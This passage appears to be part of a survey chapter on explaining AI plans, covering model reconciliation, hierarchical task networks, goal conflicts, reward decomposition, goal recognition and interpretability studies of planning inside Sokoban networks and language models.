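Every question requires a new run of the planner. Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 benchmark problems, with a three-minute limit for most of them. The planner found a new plan for all but 86. The median increase in planning time was below four seconds for each problem, although individual questions took anywhere from 245 seconds less to 117 seconds more. They also asked up to 12 questions in a row about each of 30 problems, adding each question's constraint to the previous ones. With a limit of five minutes per question, the planner completed all 12 questions for 20 of the problems.

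In some cases the constrained plan was better than the original. For example, adding the constraint from one question reduced a plan's duration from 256 to 171. Unless the planner guarantees optimal plans, a comparison therefore shows only that the planner did not find a better alternative. A user who suspects a plan is poor may well be right, and asking about it can lead to a better plan.

In a second study, 20 people used the system on the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁷ is too small for a test that compares 20 people, and appears to come from treating each person's several answers as independent. The study also measured satisfaction rather than understanding. Several participants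 wanted to know the logic behind an action, which a list of differences doesn't provide.

### Why is there no plan?

If a user asks "why fetch the key at all?", the method forbids pick-up-key and the planner finds no plan. This shows that the key is necessary, but the user may still want to know what goes wrong without it. The same question comes up when the original task has no solution.

*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) explains such failures by identifying a subgoal that any plan would have to reach but that cannot be reached. Its first example is a taxi service that cannot pick up a group of four. Any plan would at some point have three passengers in the taxi, but a new city rule allows only two.

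An unsolvable task has no plans to extract subgoals from, so the method first makes the task easier. It creates an *abstraction* by removing some facts from the model, along with every precondition and effect that mentions them. Any plan for the full task still works in the abstraction, so a subgoal that is necessary in the abstraction is also necessary in the full task.

Suppose someone has taken the robot's key away, so that key-at-start is false. The explanation then takes three steps:

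1. Find a level of detail at which the task is unsolvable. If we remove key-at-start from the model, pick-up-key requires only at-start, and the usual five-action plan works. If we put the fact back, there is no plan, so the explanation has to mention where the key is.
2. Extract the necessary subgoals from the solvable abstraction. Planning researchers call them *landmarks*. Here they include has-key, at-door, unlocked, in-room and delivered.
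3. Test the landmarks in the more detailed model and report the first that is unreachable. At-door is still reachable, but has-key is not.

The user therefore learns that every plan needs the key and that the key is no longer at the start. The test has to check the landmarks in order, because the robot may be able to reach either of two subgoals separately but not one after the other.

The method also works when a condition set by the user makes the task impossible. Suppose the key is back in its place, and the user wants the robot to go to the door first and never return. Sreedharan and colleagues compile this condition into the model, much as Krarup and colleagues compile a foil. The first unreachable subgoal is again has-key, this time because the robot can't go back for the key.

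About 120 people were recruited online to compare explanations of why an alternative delivery plan was impossible. In the first experiment, 37 of 39 people preferred an explanation based on the unreachable subgoal, with or without one failed plan as an example, to a list of three failed plans. In the second, about 75% chose an explanation that included the subgoal over one that showed only a failed plan. But two of the three options included the subgoal, so random choices would have given 67%. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that people prefer shorter explanations than that they prefer explanations that include the subgoal.

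Computing an explanation took less than a second on average for an elevator domain and about six minutes for a rover domain.

### When the user has the wrong picture of the task

A plan can also seem strange because the user is mistaken about the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction to the user's model. They write the robot's model as M^R, the user's as M^H and the robot's optimal plan as π*. The explanation is the smallest set of changes, all taken from M^R, that turns M^H into a model M̂ with

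C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂),

where C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in the changed model and C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. The robot's plan must therefore be optimal in the user's corrected model. A 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues uses the same definition.

Suppose the user's model of the parcel task lacks three facts:

- Unlock requires has-key.
- Pick-up-key requires at-start.
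- Enter makes at-door false.

The user expects the robot to go to the door, unlock it, enter and deliver. That plan costs 4 in the user's model, whereas the robot's plan costs 5.

| The user learns | Cheapest plans in the user's model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | go to the door, unlock, enter, deliver | 4 |
| that unlocking requires the key | as above, with the key picked up before or after the drive | 5 |
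| also that the robot must pick up the key at the start | only the robot's plan | 5 |
| also that entering makes at-door false | only the robot's plan | 5 |

Only the first correction is enough by itself to make the robot's plan optimal, so the method's explanation to the user is just that unlocking requires the key.

This explains why the robot fetches the key, but not why it does so before driving to the door. The user still believes that the robot could pick up the key after reaching the door, at the same cost. To explain the order, we have to require that the robot's plan have a lower cost than that alternative, which adds the second correction. The third correction doesn't matter for this plan.

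A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but the user doesn't know this. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm makes the robot's plan look optimal to them. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a separate crouching action. A *monotonic* explanation holds up whatever other true facts the user learns. In this example, it is that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

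Finding the smallest set of corrections means searching through possible models and solving a planning problem for each. In one BlocksWorld task, where a robot stacks blocks, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The explanations were often short. Two or three corrections were enough in BlocksWorld tasks with ten differences, but some logistics tasks with five differences required correcting all five.

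To save time, Chakraborti and colleagues replaced the test for optimality with simpler checks, including one that every action contributes at least one causal link. An optimal plan always passes this check, but some plans that aren't optimal also pass, such as the robot's seven-action detour. The shortcut can therefore stop too early. In two logistics tasks, it returned three corrections instead of the five in the exact answer.

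There is less evidence about how users respond to these explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. The smallest explanation is therefore not always the best for the user, and often several are equally small. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up to the 2017 paper, adds that adapting an explanation to the user's reasoning and preferences is hard even with a model of the user's beliefs.

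### Uncertainty about the user's beliefs

Model reconciliation compares the robot's model with the user's, but a robot rarely knows exactly what a user believes. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give each of the user's likely beliefs φᵢ a weight wᵢ. The probability of a possible world ω is then proportional to

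exp(sum of wᵢ over the beliefs φᵢ that are true in ω).

An explanation has to raise the probability of the statement that the user doubts.

We can apply one of their abstract examples to the robot. The robot knows that the door is locked, that a locked door means it needs the key, and that it is daytime. The user holds two beliefs, each with weight 2: that it is daytime, and that the door is never locked in the daytime. The user gives a probability of 0.5 that the robot needs the key.

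| The user accepts | Probability that the robot needs the key |
|---|---|
| nothing new | 0.5 |
| the door is locked | 0.5 |
| if the door is locked, the robot needs the key | 0.55 |
| both | 1 |

The two statements are a sufficient explanation if the user accepts both, but the user assigns a probability of only about 0.1 to both being true, because they conflict with the belief that the door is never locked in the daytime. The explanation should therefore also correct that belief. If the user accepts that it is false, the joint probability rises to 0.5.

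### The need for a correct action model

The main objection to all these methods is that they require an explicit and correct model of the actions. Suppose the robot's model omits has-key from the preconditions of unlock. The planner then produces a four-action plan that doesn't include fetching the key. The plan's causal links are consistent, and any alternative that fetches the key looks wasteful, but the real robot gets stuck at the locked door.

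Reconciliation could make this worse. Vasileiou and colleagues say the method usually assumes that the robot's model is the true one. If the user rightly believes that unlocking requires a key, the smallest correction is to remove that requirement from the user's model. Krarup and colleagues' approach at least lets the user add a constraint that forbids unlocking without the key, but this changes only the plan in that conversation, not the underlying model.

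A correct model of the task can also give a misleading explanation of a neural network. The policy described earlier learned to unlock whenever it is at the door, regardless of whether it has the key. A causal link correctly shows that unlocking requires the key, which explains why the behaviour works but not why the policy selects that action.

Several methods reduce how much the robot needs to know about the user. Krarup and colleagues don't model the user's beliefs at all, because the user's questions supply the constraints. Sreedharan and colleagues assume only that the user's model is one of a family of abstractions. In their tests on five domains, compared with using a known user model, this did not lengthen the explanations in four and added one correction in the fifth. Running times were broadly similar.

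*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model instead. The language model takes the user's question and the robot's representations, such as its database of objects, and predicts where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's. This avoids an explicit model of the user and allows explanations unrelated to optimal plans, for example when the user is mistaken about where an object is. But a wrong prediction could lead to a correction the user doesn't need.

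These methods approximate the user's model but take the robot's own model as given. Learning the robot's model from logs runs into the same problem with correlated facts as attribution does. One way to learn it is to list, as an action's preconditions, every fact that was true whenever the action succeeded. If the corridor light was on during every delivery, the preconditions of unlock would then include light-on, and ruling it out would require a successful delivery in the dark.

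### Tasks with continuous change

Real robots also have quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. *Hybrid systems* combine such quantities with discrete actions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis posted in 2026, extends contrastive questions, explanations of unsolvable tasks and model reconciliation to these systems.

Its method for contrastive questions changes the model and replans, as Krarup and colleagues do, then repeats the process with tighter limits to find a better alternative. For reconciliation, it looks for an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of constraints that can't all hold, but can if any one of them is removed. Suppose the drive to the door takes 8 minutes, the rest of the delivery takes 5, and the battery lasts 10. These three constraints rule out a delivery, but any two of them are compatible. A user who didn't know one of them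 would learn why the delivery is impossible.

The thesis also explains unsolvable tasks using waypoints that every route must pass through. It finds these waypoints by taking the longest common subsequence of the possible routes. If one route is start, corridor, lift, door and another is start, yard, lift, door, the common subsequence is start, lift, door. The method then checks which of these waypoints the robot can reach.

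Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine for every task whether a plan exists. If a planner finds no plan, the task may be impossible or the planner may have missed a plan that exists. The thesis therefore uses *bounded reachability analysis* to prove that there is no plan within a chosen limit. A longer plan could still exist.

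## Explaining actions by goals, subgoals and conflicts between goals

People often explain an action by the larger task it belongs to. Causal links leave out these tasks, but a hierarchical planner can supply them because it builds the plan by breaking larger tasks into smaller ones.

### From the delivery task to its actions

In a hierarchical task network (HTN), a *method* specifies subtasks that can replace an abstract task. For the robot, the planner replaces the first task on each line to get the next:

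1. deliver parcel
2. get into the room, deliver
3. open the door, enter, deliver
4. obtain the key, go-to-door, unlock, enter, deliver
5. pick-up-key, go-to-door, unlock, enter, deliver

We explain pick-up-key by going back up the tree. The robot picks up the key to obtain it, obtains it to open the door, opens the door to get into the room, and gets into the room to deliver the parcel.

The tree and the causal links can give different reasons for the same action. Go-to-door appears in the tree only under "open the door", which suggests that the robot would not need to drive there if the door were already open. The causal links show that enter also requires at-door, so the robot would have to drive there anyway.

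Conversely, a step can have a place in the tree without supplying a fact to any other step. Suppose the method for getting into the room includes ringing a bell before entering. No later action depends on the bell ringing, so the only reason to ring it is that the method requires it. HTN planning allows such steps. Höller and colleagues explain that its aim is to carry out a task, and that a problem need not specify a goal state.

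Such reasons are only as good as the hierarchy, which people usually write by hand. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) reports that the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, because its domain knowledge was badly written and some of its plans did not solve the problems. Tracing the steps of those plans up the hierarchy would still have given a reason for each one.

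### Explanations as proofs

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, use both kinds of reason. Their program takes a finished plan and a record of how the planner built it, and proves that a given step is necessary. It has four basic rules. A step is necessary if it

- makes a goal fact true;
- makes a fact true that another necessary step needs;
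- belongs to the task network that the planner started with; or
- comes from the decomposition of a necessary task.

For pick-up-key, these rules allow five proofs if the problem specifies both the task "deliver parcel" and the goal fact delivered. One goes straight up the tree. The other four start with the causal link to unlock. From there, a proof can go up the tree from unlock, from enter or from deliver, or follow the links all the way to the goal.

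Other rules extend causal links to abstract tasks. Because the unlock action makes the door unlocked and is part of "open the door", the program can infer that "open the door" supplies this fact to the enter action. The program can also replace detailed facts with a more general one. In a smartphone assistant example, the basic rules explain sending a picture by the goal of having it attached to an email. This is correct but odd, so another rule replaces that goal with transferring the picture, which a fax could also achieve.

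"Necessary" here means necessary only to the plan at hand. Seegebarth and colleagues point out that another plan might not need the step, as with go-back in the robot's detour.

They tested the program on a plan with 26 actions and 21 abstract tasks, allowing two seconds for each of these 47 steps. It found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, with an average of 961, and finished the search in time for 37 of the steps. It is therefore harder to choose a good explanation than to find one. The test involved no users.

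In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, Bercher, Biundo and colleagues used the same rules in an assistant that helps people connect a home cinema. They tested its explanations in a randomised trial with 59 people. All participants received step-by-step instructions, and 30 of them also saw two explanations of what a step was for. One explanation traced the video signal from the Blu-ray player through an adapter and the amplifier to the television.

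The explanations did not make people more confident that they had connected everything correctly. Average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with explanations and 4.66 without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Scores this high left little room for improvement, and some people were certain of their work even though they had forgotten cables. The explanations also appeared without being requested, and after the step they explained. The trial is therefore weak evidence against explanations given on request, and it did not measure whether people understood the plan better.

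### Which level to use

The best level depends partly on what the person is comparing the action with. Suppose they ask why the robot picks up the key rather than driving off. Both actions are part of "open the door", so neither that task nor any goal above it, such as "deliver the parcel", explains the choice. The explanation has to be the lower-level requirement that the robot obtain the key before it leaves. But if the person expected the robot to recharge its battery instead, the delivery is the right reason to give.

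It also depends on what the person knows. Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, tested this with people who built a bridge or a house in the computer game Minecraft. An HTN planner wrote the instructions in one of three ways:

- Low-level instructions described every block.
- High-level instructions named whole parts, as in "build a railing".
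- Teaching instructions described a part block by block the first time and used its name after that.

The planner tracked which parts the user knew. It could use the word "railing" only if the user already knew what a railing was or the planner had taught them. Each of the six combinations of building and strategy had 20 to 25 players.

| Average result | Low-level | Teaching | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
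| Bridge, total time | 177 s | 173 s | 276 s |
| Bridge, first railing | 49 s | 44 s | 130 s |
| Bridge, second railing | 38 s | 18 s | 13 s |
| Bridge, overall rating (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| House, total time | 172 s | 240 s | 244 s |
| House, walls | 97 s | 102 s | 76 s |
| House, first two rows of the roof | 53 s | 110 s | 155 s |

The railing had an unusual shape, so its name didn't help people much until they had built one. Walls were familiar, and people built them fastest with high-level instructions. The roof took longer because the sentence about where to build a row was hard to follow, which is a problem with the wording rather than the level of the instructions. Although these were instructions rather than answers to why-questions, "to build the railing" would be an equally poor reason for someone who doesn't know what the railing looks like.

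*Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) tested explanations at different levels of detail in a human-robot team. Participants played someone trapped in an office after an earthquake, and a robot explained why the usual way out no longer worked. The robot started with a general cause, such as a power cut, and added details, such as a locked door and a broken lift, only where the person needed them.

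After removing responses that failed a check question or took more than four minutes, the researchers had 54 responses left, covering ten scenarios. They compared the hierarchical method with one that spread detailed explanations over the plan and another that gave all the details in a preferred order.

| | Hierarchical | Spread over the plan | All details in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with participants' responses | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
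| Actions that participants questioned (3 were actually wrong) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Participants also reported the least mental effort with the hierarchical method. But it gave fewer than half as many explanations as the others, so its advantage may come from brevity as much as from hierarchy. Excluding slow responses may also have removed people who found the explanations difficult.

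### When goals compete

Sometimes the reason for a decision is a goal that the system had to give up. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, present a tool for tasks with more goals than the budget allows. Some goals are hard, which means that every plan must achieve them, and the rest are soft. Each plan must also stay within a cost bound b. The tool, based on earlier work by Eifler and others, computes all *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*. Such a subset G satisfies two conditions:

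- no plan with a cost of at most b achieves the hard goals and all of G;
- if we remove any goal from G, some plan within the bound achieves the rest.

Suppose the robot has three soft goals: to deliver the parcel, to switch off the light at the start, and to post a notice on the door. The delivery takes five actions, and the light and the notice each add one. If the robot skips the delivery, it can do the other two in three actions.

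| Actions the battery allows | Minimal unsolvable goal subsets |
|---|---|
| 5 | {parcel, light}, {parcel, notice} |
| 6 | {parcel, light, notice} |
| 7 | none |

With enough battery for six actions, the robot might deliver the parcel and switch off the light. If someone asks why it doesn't post the notice, the tool looks up the subsets that contain the notice. The answer is that to post it, the robot would have to give up either delivering the parcel or switching off the light.

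Goals can also concern how a plan works. In Eifler and Hoffmann's example, two trucks deliver packages with limited fuel. A user may want the red truck to avoid a certain road, or the same truck to carry two particular packages. These wishes conflict, which explains why the truck uses that road.

Krarup and colleagues' replanning method would answer the question about the notice with one alternative plan, such as posting the notice and leaving the light on. A goal subset covers all plans within the bound, so it also shows that the robot could give up the parcel instead. Some people may want both kinds of answer. In Sreedharan and colleagues' second experiment on impossible delivery plans, the most popular of the three options, with 44%, combined the unreachable subgoal with an example of a failed plan.

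Eifler and Hoffmann tested their tool on six planning researchers from a group at their own university. Each goal was worth 1 to 3 points, and participants had up to ten attempts to find a plan with a high total. The three who could ask the tool questions all reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the other three, one gave up after five attempts, and the remaining two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. Those with access to explanations rated the explanations' helpfulness at 3.66 out of 5. The study is too small to establish a benefit, and all six participants already knew the underlying method. Almost everyone started with an impossible set of goals, and the tool couldn't yet explain why it was impossible.

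### Why a share for each goal is not enough

One could instead use Shapley values to divide the cost among the goals. If v(S) is the cost of the cheapest plan that achieves the goals in S, the shares are 4.5 for the parcel, 1 for the light and 1.5 for the notice, which add up to 7. The notice has a larger share than the light because posting it without delivering the parcel would require a separate drive to the door. These shares are useful for dividing a cost, but they are the same for every battery size, so they don't show which goals conflict.

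We can include the battery by setting v(S) to 1 if the goals in S are impossible together and 0 otherwise. If the battery lasts for six actions, only the full set is impossible, and each goal gets a share of 1/3. But each goal would also get 1/3 if no two of them were compatible, for example because each took the robot to a different building and used up the battery. The user has to give up one goal in the first case and two in the second. Since the shares are the same, the user needs to see which subsets of goals are impossible to tell these cases apart.

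### A separate value for each reward

A policy trained by reinforcement learning often has no written goals or hierarchy, but it does have a reward, which may come from several sources. *Reward decomposition* keeps a separate estimate of the expected return for each source c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The agent chooses the action whose estimates have the highest sum. Each estimate must predict the rewards from one source of reward when the agent follows this rule. If each were trained for an agent that pursued only that source, the estimates would not add up to the return of the actual policy.

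Suppose the robot gets a reward of 6 for a delivery and loses 1 for every action. In one building it can go back for a forgotten key, but in another it can't, and the run ends at the locked door.

| First action | Delivery | Actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up-key, either building | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| go-to-door, if it can go back | 6 | −7 | −1 |
| go-to-door, if it can't go back | 0 | −1 | −1 |

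Picking up the key first is better by 2 in both buildings, but for different reasons. In the first building it saves two actions. In the second it takes four more actions but secures the delivery, which is worth 6.

The explanation can only be as detailed as the list of rewards. In buildings A and B from the discussion of reinforcement learning, the robot used the key to open the door in A and delivered it to the recipient in B. The only reward was for delivery, so decomposing the reward adds nothing to the explanation. An engineer could train an additional estimate of whether the robot will get through the door, without counting it in the reward. Picking up the key first would raise this estimate from 0 to 1 in A, while in B it would be 1 with or without the key.

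### Learned subgoals

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* gives a learned agent subgoals. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as obtaining the key, and a low-level policy carries it out. A common form of subtask is the *option*, which has its own policy, a set of states where it can start and a set of end states that act as the subgoal. To explain why the robot is turning left, the program can look up the current option and report that the robot is going to get the key.

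Saulières counts 54 works that train policies people can understand directly. The largest group, 20 works, uses hierarchical policies, but only 12 of those focus on interpretability, since researchers developed the approach mainly to improve performance. In three of the works, a planner arranges named high-level actions and the agent learns how to carry out each one. In another, Rietz and colleagues (2023) combine a hierarchical policy with reward decomposition to explain both the overall policy and single actions.

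A learned subgoal need not match a human concept. An option that ends wherever the robot has the key may be named "obtain the key", but so might one that ends at the key's usual place, even if the key is gone. Moving the key would distinguish them. Another useful test is to force the high-level policy to choose a different option. If the robot's actions stay the same, the option was not guiding them.

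### Testing an assigned goal

For a policy without explicit subgoals, an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, and a plausible goal can be wrong. *Goal recognition* compares the possible goals systematically. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, do this for task hierarchies using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal).

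Their full model estimates how likely an agent with a given goal is to choose each method and each order of steps. They also test a simpler version, which sets P(actions | goal) in proportion to exp(−(c⁺ − c)), where c is the cost of the cheapest plan for the goal and c⁺ is the cost of the cheapest one that also includes the observed actions. The more the observed actions add to the cost of reaching a goal, the less likely it is that the agent has that goal.

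Suppose the robot's goal is either to deliver the parcel or just to reach the door, and both are equally likely at first. Picking up the key first fits the shortest delivery plan but adds one action to the trip to the door, so the probability of delivery rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If the robot drives to the door first instead, delivery would take two extra actions, and its probability falls to about 0.12.

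Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals. When they observed every action, the full model's top prediction was at first correct more often than that of an earlier HTN method, but later it was correct less often.

| Share of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, top guess correct | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
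| Earlier method | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Full model, correct goal among top three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |

Even a high probability shows only that a goal fits better than the others on the list. A policy that has memorised the five actions behaves just like a planner whose goal is to deliver the parcel, so goal recognition gives both the same score. To tell them apart, we need a situation in which they would act differently, such as one where the door is already unlocked and the optimal delivery plan no longer includes the key. If the robot still fetches the key, it is not doing so to open the door, although it might need the key for something else, such as handing it to the recipient. If it leaves the key behind, its behaviour depends on whether the key is useful, but we would have to examine the network's activations to find out whether it represents the delivery as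 a goal.

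## Finding plans inside trained neural networks

LIME and SHAP can't distinguish a policy that plans its actions from one that has memorised them if their outputs always match. Any plan a network forms exists only in its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, so a written model of the task can't reveal it either.

### Reading a concept, then changing it

Researchers look for such plans in three steps:

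1. Choose a concept that a planner would need, such as "the robot will unlock the door later".
2. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. A linear probe computes a score w_k · g for each possible answer k, where g is the vector of activations and w_k is a learned direction. The answer with the highest score is its prediction.
3. Change the activations along that direction, for instance from g to g + w_k, and let the network continue. If the network uses the concept, its behaviour should change accordingly.

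We could push the robot's initial activations towards "will not unlock". If the robot then drove off without the key, this would be evidence that it normally fetches the key because it is going to unlock the door.

A probe that predicts well is weaker evidence of a plan, because it may only be repeating an input. On its usual deliveries, the robot will unlock the door later exactly when the fact "unlocked" is false, so a probe can predict the unlocking from that fact alone. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input for comparison.

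The network may also hold information that it never uses, or that requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning.

### A plan for every square of a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and reward, without an explicit model of the rules. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each pass is called a "tick". Each layer's activations follow the layout of the board, with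 32 numbers per square.

Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts on every square:

- *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

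The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and some changed when the direct way was blocked. To measure this process, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted the agent's later moves more and more accurately over these ticks, as one would expect if the network was improving its plan.

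The interventions used levels built with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each intervention added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and pointed the agent or the box towards the long one. It counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent takes the long route | With random directions | Box takes the long route | With random directions |
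|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were about as large as the learned ones, but their success rates varied widely between draws. The box result is therefore much more convincing in layer 3 than in layer 1.

### Good predictions with little effect on behaviour

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same type of network on standard difficult levels instead of specially built ones. They made the smallest change to the activations h that raised a probe's score to a chosen value α:

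h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's direction. If the score is already α or higher, nothing changes. If α is too low, the intervention may have no effect, and if it is too high, the agent may start to act at random.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1 score) | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
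| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines how many of the relevant cases a probe finds with how often the cases it flags are correct. The causal effect is the share of interventions that changed the agent's action as intended. The next-box probe had an F1 score of 74.2%, not far below the box-direction probe's 86.4%, but its average causal effect was only about a ninth as large. Of the four probes, only the box-direction probe had a strong causal effect.

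In the more generous best-case column, an intervention counts as a success if any of the three other directions works without getting a box stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues added this column because the network tended to resist pushes that would trap a box. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

The probe for the agent's moves had little effect here, although Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent in over 90% of cases. A likely reason, given in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), is that the agent's own planned path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes first.

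The 2025 study also uses no probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them store paths. High activation in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

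The weights between the channels show how the network builds a plan. Some weights extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Success on a task chosen on the basis of the proposed mechanism is better evidence for that mechanism than an accurate probe.

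This is good evidence that the network has a plan, but not that it chooses among several complete plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none.

### Attribution between parts of a network

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could wait until the end of a line to choose a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, does this. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

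Researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through an *attribution graph*. To build one, they first train a more readable replacement for part of the model. The replacement used here had 30 million *features*, of which only a few are active on any input, and many match a recognisable concept. The graph's nodes are the active features, and each arrow measures how much one feature directly raises or lowers another. Researchers can compute these effects exactly if they hold fixed the model's normalisation and its attention patterns, which determine which parts of the text it draws on.

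Input attribution leaves out the steps between a network's input and its output. Suppose one robot network connects key-at-start directly to the action pick-up-key. In another, key-at-start activates an internal feature for "unlock later", which then activates pick-up-key. SHAP gives key-at-start the same score in both networks, but the attribution graph has one arrow for the first and two for the second. Shapley Flow also assigns credit to arrows, but its arrows represent causes in the world rather than connections inside the network.

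In the poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

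Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, adds that the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, which makes wishful interpretation less likely. But the published graphs are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe the replacement model, so the experiments on the original model matter more.

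### Planning a word and writing towards it

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a language model. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a later word (*forward planning*) and to write a context that suits that word (*backward planning*). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin may cause the model to produce the last word, but the model would write "is" before any capital, so the sentence gives no evidence of backward planning.

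They tested both conditions on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely.

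The results were weaker for rhyming couplets. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, while they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the wording of the steered lines made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original wording did. The models planned forwards but showed little sign of planning backwards.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the missing word. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. The two results are compatible if the wording carries some information about the rhyme, but not enough to help a model already being steered towards it.

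Maar and colleagues also changed the rhyme in every model by altering the activations at the last word of the first line. This doesn't prove planning, because a model that improvises also has to look up which sound to rhyme with. Altering the activations at the line break is more informative, and it worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest case of a concept that a probe can detect but the model does not use. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

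| Model | Probe reads the rhyme at the line break | New rhyme after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | up to 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | near zero |

Qwen and Llama instead kept using the rhyme word at the end of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, but even the lower end of its confidence interval (48% to 78%) is far above zero.

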